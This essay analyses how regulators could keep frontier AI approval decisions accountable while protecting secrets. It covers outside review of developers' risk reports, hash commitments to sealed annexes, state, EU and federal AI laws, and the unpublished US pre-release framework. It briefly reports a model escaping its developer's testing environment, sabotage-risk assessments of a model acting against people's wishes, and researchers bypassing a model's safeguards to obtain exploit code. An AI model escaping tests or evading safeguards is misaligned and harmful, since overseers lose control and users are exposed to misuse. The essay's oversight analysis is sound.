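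The system did much less to catch false or missing facts. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four without appointing an outside lawyer. One might not have helped, because many of the missing facts were in the FBI's files, where the inspector general found them. An advocate in a model review would similarly need the power to demand the developer's test records, as well as access to whatever the developer chose to submit.

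### Outside reviewers of AI risk reports

AI developers have started letting outsiders read confidential risk reports and comment publicly on the redactions. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic and found that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a fuller account of how an outside reviewer can check redactions. Anthropic had argued in its report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. It gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR judged the redactions by their scope, Anthropic's stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text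 affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions to intellectual property and the other to public safety. METR thought one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one passage could have been published with little downside.

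METR found bigger problems in the published text. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 surveyed employees believed the model could be turned into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured them. METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

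Anthropic chose METR as the reviewer and could veto the review. Anthropic used its editing rights once, when METR reworded a minor point to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though these companies give it significant free use of their models.

This kind of review is weakest on omissions. A company can avoid criticism of its redactions by leaving awkward evidence out of the report from the start. METR learned other information from Anthropic in private correspondence and did not assess whether it belonged in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers a different Anthropic report, has the same gap.

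METR has been willing to criticise the company. METR (2026) wrote of that second report that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, although other evidence led it to agree that the risk was very low. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. Such a sentence is very easy to include, and readers can learn from it whether they are missing something that matters.

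METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate. But readers in November 2026 could not see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

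METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public report that August, the company had put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and included a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was arguably accurate but misleading, and only someone with both versions could have noticed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

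A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He has a good point, since Anthropic had already shown the same evidence to a private organisation of its choice. A parliamentary committee may leak more easily than a small nonprofit, but that risk is a reason to take care in how the report is shared.

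### Releasing the record later, or only in total

Some secrets become harmless with time, so an agency can promise to publish them on a fixed date or after a particular event. The Federal Reserve, for example, publishes transcripts after five years. Security researchers more often use an event. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, gives a company 90 days to fix one. If the company meets that deadline, the team normally publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. In 2025 the team also began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affected and when the deadline would expire.

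An AI agency could treat its annex the same way. It might release the methods testers used to bypass a safeguard 30 days after the developer replaced the safeguard, and the test tasks once the agency retired them. Instructions that would help someone make a weapon have no safe release date and should stay in the annex.

Delayed release lets outsiders check almost everything eventually, but too late to change the decision. Longer delays also deter officials less. For example, an official who plans to join the developer in two years has little reason to worry about a file that opens in ten years.

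Promised release dates also slip. In 1992 Congress ordered the government to release its records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017, unless the president found that the harm from release outweighed the public interest. Presidents Trump and Biden both postponed part of the release, and some records stayed secret until 2025. A safer rule would make release automatic unless a judge agrees to an extension.

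Aggregate reporting means publishing totals or averages instead of individual records, which avoids the wait. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes company-wide figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. An approval agency could report how many models it had refused, how often it had relaxed a test at a developer's request, and whether it had decided in favour of large developers more often than small ones. Such totals would hide a single favour but might reveal a habit of favouring one group.

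Publishing only totals or averages does little to hide individual results when there are few developers. Suppose an agency reports that five models averaged 12 on a hazard test, and four of the developers have published their scores, which total 46. All five scores must add up to 60, so anyone can work out that the fifth model scored 14. With so few cases, an agency often has to choose between a figure too broad to be useful and one that reveals a company's result.

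### Committing to an annex with a hash

If the annex stays secret for years, officials could quietly change it after something goes wrong. A cryptographic commitment prevents this without revealing the contents. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, such as the model-weight fingerprint described earlier.

1. Staff put the annex into a single file, A, and stop editing it. Even an extra space would change the code.
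2. A computer generates a random string, r, of 256 bits.
3. The computer joins r to the front of A and runs the result through a standard hash function, SHA-256. The output is h = SHA-256(r ‖ A), which is 64 characters long.
4. On decision day the agency prints h in the public decision. It keeps r and A secret, and gives copies of both to the inspector general.
5. Years later, an authorised reader receives r and A, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the printed h.

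If the two codes match, the reader has the same annex the agency had on decision day. To substitute another version, officials would need a different file and string that produced the same code. The best known general method for finding two inputs with the same code takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer can make.

The random string r prevents outsiders from guessing the annex's contents. Suppose the annex were a standard form on which the only unknown was a score from 0 to 100. Without r, an outsider could hash all 101 possible versions and see which one matched. Adding r means they would also have to guess a string with 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

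An agency could hash each document separately, with its own random string, and publish the list of codes. It could then release one document early and prove that the document had been in the annex, without revealing the rest. Given the unnamed weaknesses of December 2026, a cautious agency might also publish a second code from a function with a different design, such as SHA-3.

Officials could still cheat by claiming to have lost r, so the inspector general needs a copy. They could also publish codes for several versions of the annex and later open the most convenient one, unless the law allowed only one annex for each decision.

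A matching code also doesn't prove that the annex is true or complete. If an official deletes a failed test from the annex the day before the decision, the code will still match. If the FDA had hashed its file on Aduhelm, the hash would have proved only that nobody had altered the file since. Most of the meetings would still have been missing from it. The reader therefore has to compare the annex with something the official didn't control, such as the public list of registered tests or the developer's own log of contacts.

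### Comparing the devices

The ratings below are rough judgements of how each device would work in a model approval.

| Device | Secrecy kept | Capture it could expose | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted decision with annex | High | Reasons that don't support the outcome | Low | Same day |
| Index of withheld documents | High, if entries are worded carefully | Excessive secrecy | Low to moderate | Same day if routine, often years through a lawsuit |
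| Protective order | Moderate | Errors and favourable treatment in the evidence | High | Weeks, before the decision |
| Cleared participants | Moderate | A weak safety analysis | High | Months, before the decision |
| Appointed advocate, with opinions published later | High | One-sided arguments | Moderate | Weeks for the advocate, a year or more for the public |
| Outside review of redactions | High | Selective redaction and misleading summaries | Moderate | Weeks to months |
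| Delayed release | High until the release | Almost anything on file | Low | Months to decades |
| Aggregate reporting | High with many cases, low with few | A pattern of favouring some applicants | Low | Once or twice a year |
| Hash commitment | Very high | Later changes to the file | Very low | Seconds |

The simpler devices work well together. An agency could publish a redacted decision, an index and a hash on the same day, and set dates for releasing what it had withheld. But none of these would let anyone contest the secret evidence while the agency could still change its decision. That would require an appointed advocate who could read the annex under a protective order, with help from technical experts. METR's March review took about three weeks, including the company's revisions, so an advocate's review need not add months to an approval.

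### When the readers are captured

Most of these methods ask the public to trust a small group of readers instead of the agency, and a developer may find a small group easier to win over than the public. The readers deal with the same company repeatedly, may want to work there, and may soften their criticism to keep their access. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened, because they can't see what the readers saw.

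Gyges (2026) makes this case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

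Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Those conditions don't cover friendships or a shared outlook. METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports is evidence that METR doesn't approve whatever it reads, but Gyges is right that it lacks authority. Anthropic decided how much METR could see and how much of that it could publish. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

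Adding readers helps only if they are independent. Suppose each reader has a 30 percent chance of keeping quiet about a serious problem. The chance that three independent readers all keep quiet is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 percent. If the developer chose all three and they share friends and funders, they may well keep quiet together, and the chance could stay close to 30 percent.

Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely. If ten readers each have a 1 percent chance of leaking the annex, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10 percent. Attackers may also target the readers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. METR (2026) also explains that it limits the damage by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, and that only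 the researchers directly involved with an unreleased model know about it. An agency could similarly show the biology tasks only to biologists and the security findings only to security experts, so that few people would have the whole annex.

Neither the developer nor the agency should choose the readers. A court or legislature could appoint them for fixed terms, pay them from public funds and bar them from working for the developer for some years afterwards. They should be free to publish a disagreement without the developer's consent, once someone independent has checked it for dangerous details. At least one reader should have a reason to object, as the lawyers in a trade case do, because neutral readers may not look as hard for mistakes.

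## How AI laws and bills divide public from confidential information

Anthropic could pick METR as its reviewer, and veto the result, partly because no US law required an outside review. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but these mostly specify what developers must publish. Bills in Congress would go further by licensing evaluators and giving the government power to block a model.

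### California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first of the state laws and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, which results it treats as dangerous and how it protects its model weights. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.

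The state's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public doesn't. Developers have 15 days to tell it about a "critical safety incident", such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. Large developers also send it a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year. Because there are so few large developers, the summary may have to be very vague to avoid identifying them.

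A developer may redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full text for five years. It doesn't have to send the full text to the state, so no official routinely checks whether redactions hide dangers or embarrassing facts. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but would first need a reason to suspect one.

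A developer can also omit information without redacting anything, because SB 53 requires only summaries of assessments and their results. The law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits such omissions, but an outsider would have trouble spotting them.

The bill's July draft, two months before passage, would have made more information public than the final law does. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of that draft, large developers would have had to post their assessments of internal-use risks on their websites. The final law requires the confidential summaries instead. The draft would also have made a developer publish its reasoning if it released a model that posed a catastrophic risk, and disclose any limits it had placed on what outside evaluators could tell the public or the government.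 The committee also wanted annual third-party audits from 2030. The final law includes none of these three measures.

California's constitution requires legislators to justify any new limit on public access to official records. The Legislature justified exempting incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports by saying that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold parts of these reports but a poor one to exempt every report in full and permanently, since the date of an incident, for example, would rarely help an attacker.

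California's SB 53 gives nobody the job of verifying compliance, as Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) points out. The analysis dismisses the law as mere "disclosure of intent", which is a little harsh because the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds that, across the states, the most demanding bills failed and the ones that became law resembled what companies already did.

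### Redactions since January 2026

The best-documented examples come from Anthropic, which published a framework for complying with SB 53 separate from its voluntary safety policy. In February 2026 it issued a *Risk Report* of about 100 pages under the voluntary policy. The table of contents gives the subject of every appendix near the end except one, which it lists only as redacted. Anthropic's August report withheld the account of an incident, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* named that account as one of three things that would settle the questions the report raised.

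SB 53's redaction rule covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. A company can therefore publish a compliance document with little detail and no redactions, and put the sensitive detail in a voluntary report, where it sets its own redaction rules. The heaviest redactions described earlier were in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research speed, a report that SB 53 didn't require.

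Stricter rules for voluntary reports could lead developers to stop writing them. Counting redactions is a bad way to compare developers, because one that redacts nothing may be publishing less.

### New York's new office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

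The final version of New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The original New York bill would have given the public a redacted safety plan and let the state attorney general read the full one. Under the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

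The department can write detailed rules as well as enforce them, so New York will have something closer to a regulator than California does. The public will know to blame the department if enforcement is weak, and companies will know to lobby it.

### The EU's fuller file

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees these developers. Most leading Western developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, that sets out how to comply. Those that follow it send the AI Office their safety framework and, normally by the time a model goes on sale, a detailed report on its risks.

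The Code entitles the public to much less. A developer has to publish a summary of its framework and model reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The Act also requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, but that is more useful to copyright holders than to people worried about weapons.

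California lets the public read most of what the state gets about a released model, while in the EU the regulator can read far more than the public. The EU's approach makes officials better informed but leaves outsiders less able to judge them.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential, to protect trade secrets, source code, inspections and national security, among other things. According to the Act's preamble, this should encourage trust and constructive cooperation between authorities. As noted earlier, that argument is weaker for documents that companies have to hand over.

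Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for a document. Officials may refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The requester has to show that interest, which is hard to do without having read the document.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 9925. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that the bill had been referred to two committees, with no further action. Trahan has since revised it, but the details here come from the July text.

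The strictest duties would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would see unredacted records, interview staff and write a report at least every six months. In each report, the evaluator would have to describe any important limits on its access and certify that it had left out nothing material.

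The evaluator would send its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary for AI Security at the same time. Biogen saw much of the FDA's briefing on Aduhelm in draft, so sending the report to both at once is a useful safeguard, though the bill doesn't forbid evaluators to share drafts earlier. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Readers would be able to see where the developer had removed text from the evaluator's report, whereas in California the developer writes the summary itself and can leave out a detail without a visible gap.

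The permitted grounds for redaction resemble California's but also include personal privacy and the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last phrase could cover almost anything about safeguards, including evidence that they don't work. The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to rule on a redaction they thought too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule and could read the full report first. A journalist or researcher could not ask for a ruling. An Under Secretary who wanted to protect a company could also accept its redactions without publishing a reason.

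The bill treats unredacted copies inconsistently. Large developers below the top tier would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. One provision gives the Under Secretary and the attorney general access to a redacted audit report. Another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. As drafted, the attorney general, who would bring any lawsuit, might be entitled only to the redacted version.

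The evaluators' reports, the summaries and the supporting material that reached the Under Secretary would be exempt from FOIA. Officials could withhold any page of them without showing that its release would do harm, and the exemption has no end date. It doesn't cover incident reports or the full text of redacted transparency reports, which officials could withhold only under FOIA's ordinary exemptions.

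A blanket exemption has some justification, because the reports would hold several companies' most sensitive secrets in one place, and evaluators might write more frankly if they knew that no court could order publication. The public would also get the developer's redacted copy. But a FOIA lawsuit is the only way for an outsider to make the government justify each redaction, and the bill would rule out such lawsuits for reports that the developer itself had redacted. The bill's sponsors included no findings to explain the exemption, whereas California's legislators had to include them.

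Some of the sponsors described the bill as more open than it is. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin called a model's recent escape from its developer's testing environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But under the bill, the developer would report such an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary. Congress and the president would receive anonymised, combined figures once a year, starting in 2028.

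### The Senate talks and the December bills

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in 2026. Under the terms summarised in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge a block in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

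The senators had not published any text, so nobody outside the talks could check whether a block would come with public reasons. According to Stan, Reuters had the terms from four people, including a lobbyist taking part in the negotiations. At least one lobbyist therefore knew the terms of a proposed law on approving AI models before the public did. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

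Other legislators have since proposed their own bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with the SAFE AI Act, a draft by three House members, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from enforcing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug regulation, because a developer would need approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues think this requirement would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice.

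### What officials have to disclose

The table leaves out New York, whose publication duties match California's, and the Senate draft.

| Question | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the developer publish? | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | A summary of training content, and safety summaries where necessary | A framework, a report on each new model, and redacted audits or evaluators' reports |
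| What does only the government receive? | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, unredacted documents and evaluators' urgent warnings |
| Who redacts, and on what grounds? | The developer, for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other laws | The developer, to protect safeguards and commercial information | The developer, on California's grounds plus privacy and risk-prevention mechanisms |
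| Must officials publish reasons? | No | No general duty, though the company must receive reasons for a binding decision | For some decisions |
| Must officials log their contacts? | No | Senior officials and managers list meetings with lobbyists under a general Commission policy | No |

The first three rows list many duties for developers, but the last two list few for officials. Although California does not approve AI models, a company could still capture its enforcement decisions. SB 53 depends on the attorney general to enforce it, and a developer with enough influence could persuade the attorney general not to sue, a choice that nobody has to explain.

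The FRONTIER Act is a partial exception, because it would require reasons for several decisions about a dangerous model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model provisionally for up to 45 days, then issue a renewable final order lasting 90 days.

| Decision by officials | Written reasons | Who must receive them |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a model provisionally | A preliminary basis | The developer, and congressional committees within three days |
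| Issue or renew a final order | Yes | The public, with redactions |
| Lift an order | Yes | The public, with redactions |
| Refuse to lift an order | Yes | The developer |
| Let an order expire | A basis | Congressional committees within seven days |
| Accept a disputed redaction | Not required | Nobody |
| Ignore an evaluator's warning | Not required | Nobody |

The duty to publish reasons for lifting an order is valuable because a developer would lobby for that decision. But a Secretary could avoid the duty by waiting for the 90 days to run out, in which case an explanation would go to the committees but not to the public.

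The last row matters most. If an evaluator finds that a model it had passed now poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours and send the Under Secretary and the developer a supplemental report within seven days. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the referral or the report. If the Secretary does nothing, the public might first learn of the problem from the next regular report, which could be six months away, and the developer would then have 30 days to publish its redacted copy. The developer's plan for fixing the problem, and the evaluator's opinion of the plan, would go only to the government.

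General administrative law wouldn't fill the gap. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to act against the use of unapproved drugs in lethal injections, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A developer could challenge a final order that blocked its model, but people who thought the Secretary should have blocked a model probably couldn't get a court to review the decision not to.

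A short delay before publishing warnings would deal with two problems. A notice that a model is about to help someone build a weapon could attract the wrong users before the developer has fixed it, and some warnings will be false alarms that damage a company needlessly. The Secretary could have 30 days to act on a referral and would then have to publish the decision and the reasons for it, with the dangerous details in a confidential annex. Licensed evaluators could also copy METR, which tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see.

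The larger omission is that neither SB 53 nor the July bill requires officials to record who asked them to accept a redaction, delay an order or drop a case. Under the Commission's general policy, the public would learn of a lobbyist's meeting with a manager at the AI Office, but not of a developer's engineers persuading the Office's junior technical staff to change a test. In the United States, outsiders could request officials' emails under FOIA or California's records law, but they would have to know what to ask for. Under the July bill, an official could also try to withhold an email to the Under Secretary as "supporting material" for an evaluator's report.

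## The unpublished US framework for reviewing frontier models

While Congress debated these bills, the Trump administration was already reviewing frontier models under its own rules. It published the executive order that called for the rules but has refused to release the rules themselves.

### The order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It concerns AI models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of this ability. The director of the NSA would then decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

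In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask the government whether its model was covered and, if so, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together. Under the order, the 30 days come before this early release to partners, so the public could wait longer than the 30 days that news reports often describe.

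The order rules out using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights enforceable in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

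### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm on June 12, the company received a Commerce Department directive to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

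Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The public could read this one only because Bloomberg published it on June 16.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis is doubtful. Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from all countries. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology can count as an export, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough of those answers, though Commerce's past rules give that argument little support.

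Commerce didn't give Anthropic specific details of its security concern in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave the fullest public explanation 18 days later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. The company trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time.

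If that account is right, Commerce withdrew a product with hundreds of millions of users over something older models could already do. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders had no comparable government account to check it against. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests models. *CAISI Letter* (2026), which Senator Budd's office sent that June, cites reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The public heard from Anthropic, rather than from CAISI itself, that CAISI's researchers thought the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

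On June 26 Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to go to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter credited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating. Commerce lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

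Anthropic published its own list of commitments on June 30. It promised to give government testers early access to its models, staff to work with, and a large amount of computing power. Outsiders can't tell which of these promises, if any, Commerce had demanded. This help may improve the tests, but it could also make the government dependent on a company whose models it has to judge.

An outsider would have had trouble challenging either decision, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its notice-and-comment and judicial review provisions. Kessler told the committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the June 12 letter and did not have to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that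 apply to everyone.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on June 26. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for this limit. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer systems. OpenAI accepted the limit as the best route to a broad release within weeks, and later released the models broadly.

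Accounts differ on how much power officials had over the list of partners. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Officials could remove a company from a list that needed their approval, but perhaps not from one they only received.

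### A clearinghouse and a finished framework

On July 14 the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse created under the June order. Companies and agencies use it to report software flaws and coordinate fixes. The announcement did not identify the participating companies, the terms of participation or the program's legal authority, though Anthropic had already promised to take part.

GOLD EAGLE depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections were due to expire on September 30, and a senior official acknowledged that the program would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension. Congress therefore had to decide whether to renew the protections while the program's terms were still unpublished.

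On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the review framework was finished. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day several technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, went to Washington to review what Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, called the "current draft".

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarises press reports on the parts of the framework that leaked. The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. During a 30-day review, the developer restricts its own employees' access to the model, keeps it in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. None of the reports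 mentions a log of the officials' contacts with the developer.

Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and ongoing changes to the document, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

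### The lawsuit and the index

Protect Democracy is a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States. On August 7, it asked four agencies for the text of the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms, the participating companies and the legal authority for both programs, in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) and three matching requests. One agency, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The group sued on September 1 and asked for the records by the end of the month. It argued that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so an answer on the usual timetable would come too late to be useful.

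More than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to release the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request under an agreement with the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials then declined to produce key documents despite that agreement. On October 30 ONCD sent a letter on behalf of all four agencies with a Vaughn index, an itemised list of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that the government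 had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, withheld every page and said it could not separate out any part for release. As of its November 6 report, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the records.

The index lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31, a seven-page draft executive order dated May 24, and 28 messages to AI companies. The messages, nearly all emails, name the trusted partners that officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The index lists no record described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

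The messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were already clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework. At that point they were either applying unfinished rules or deciding case by case. They kept clearing partners after the framework was complete, which suggests that it was in use and not merely a proposal.

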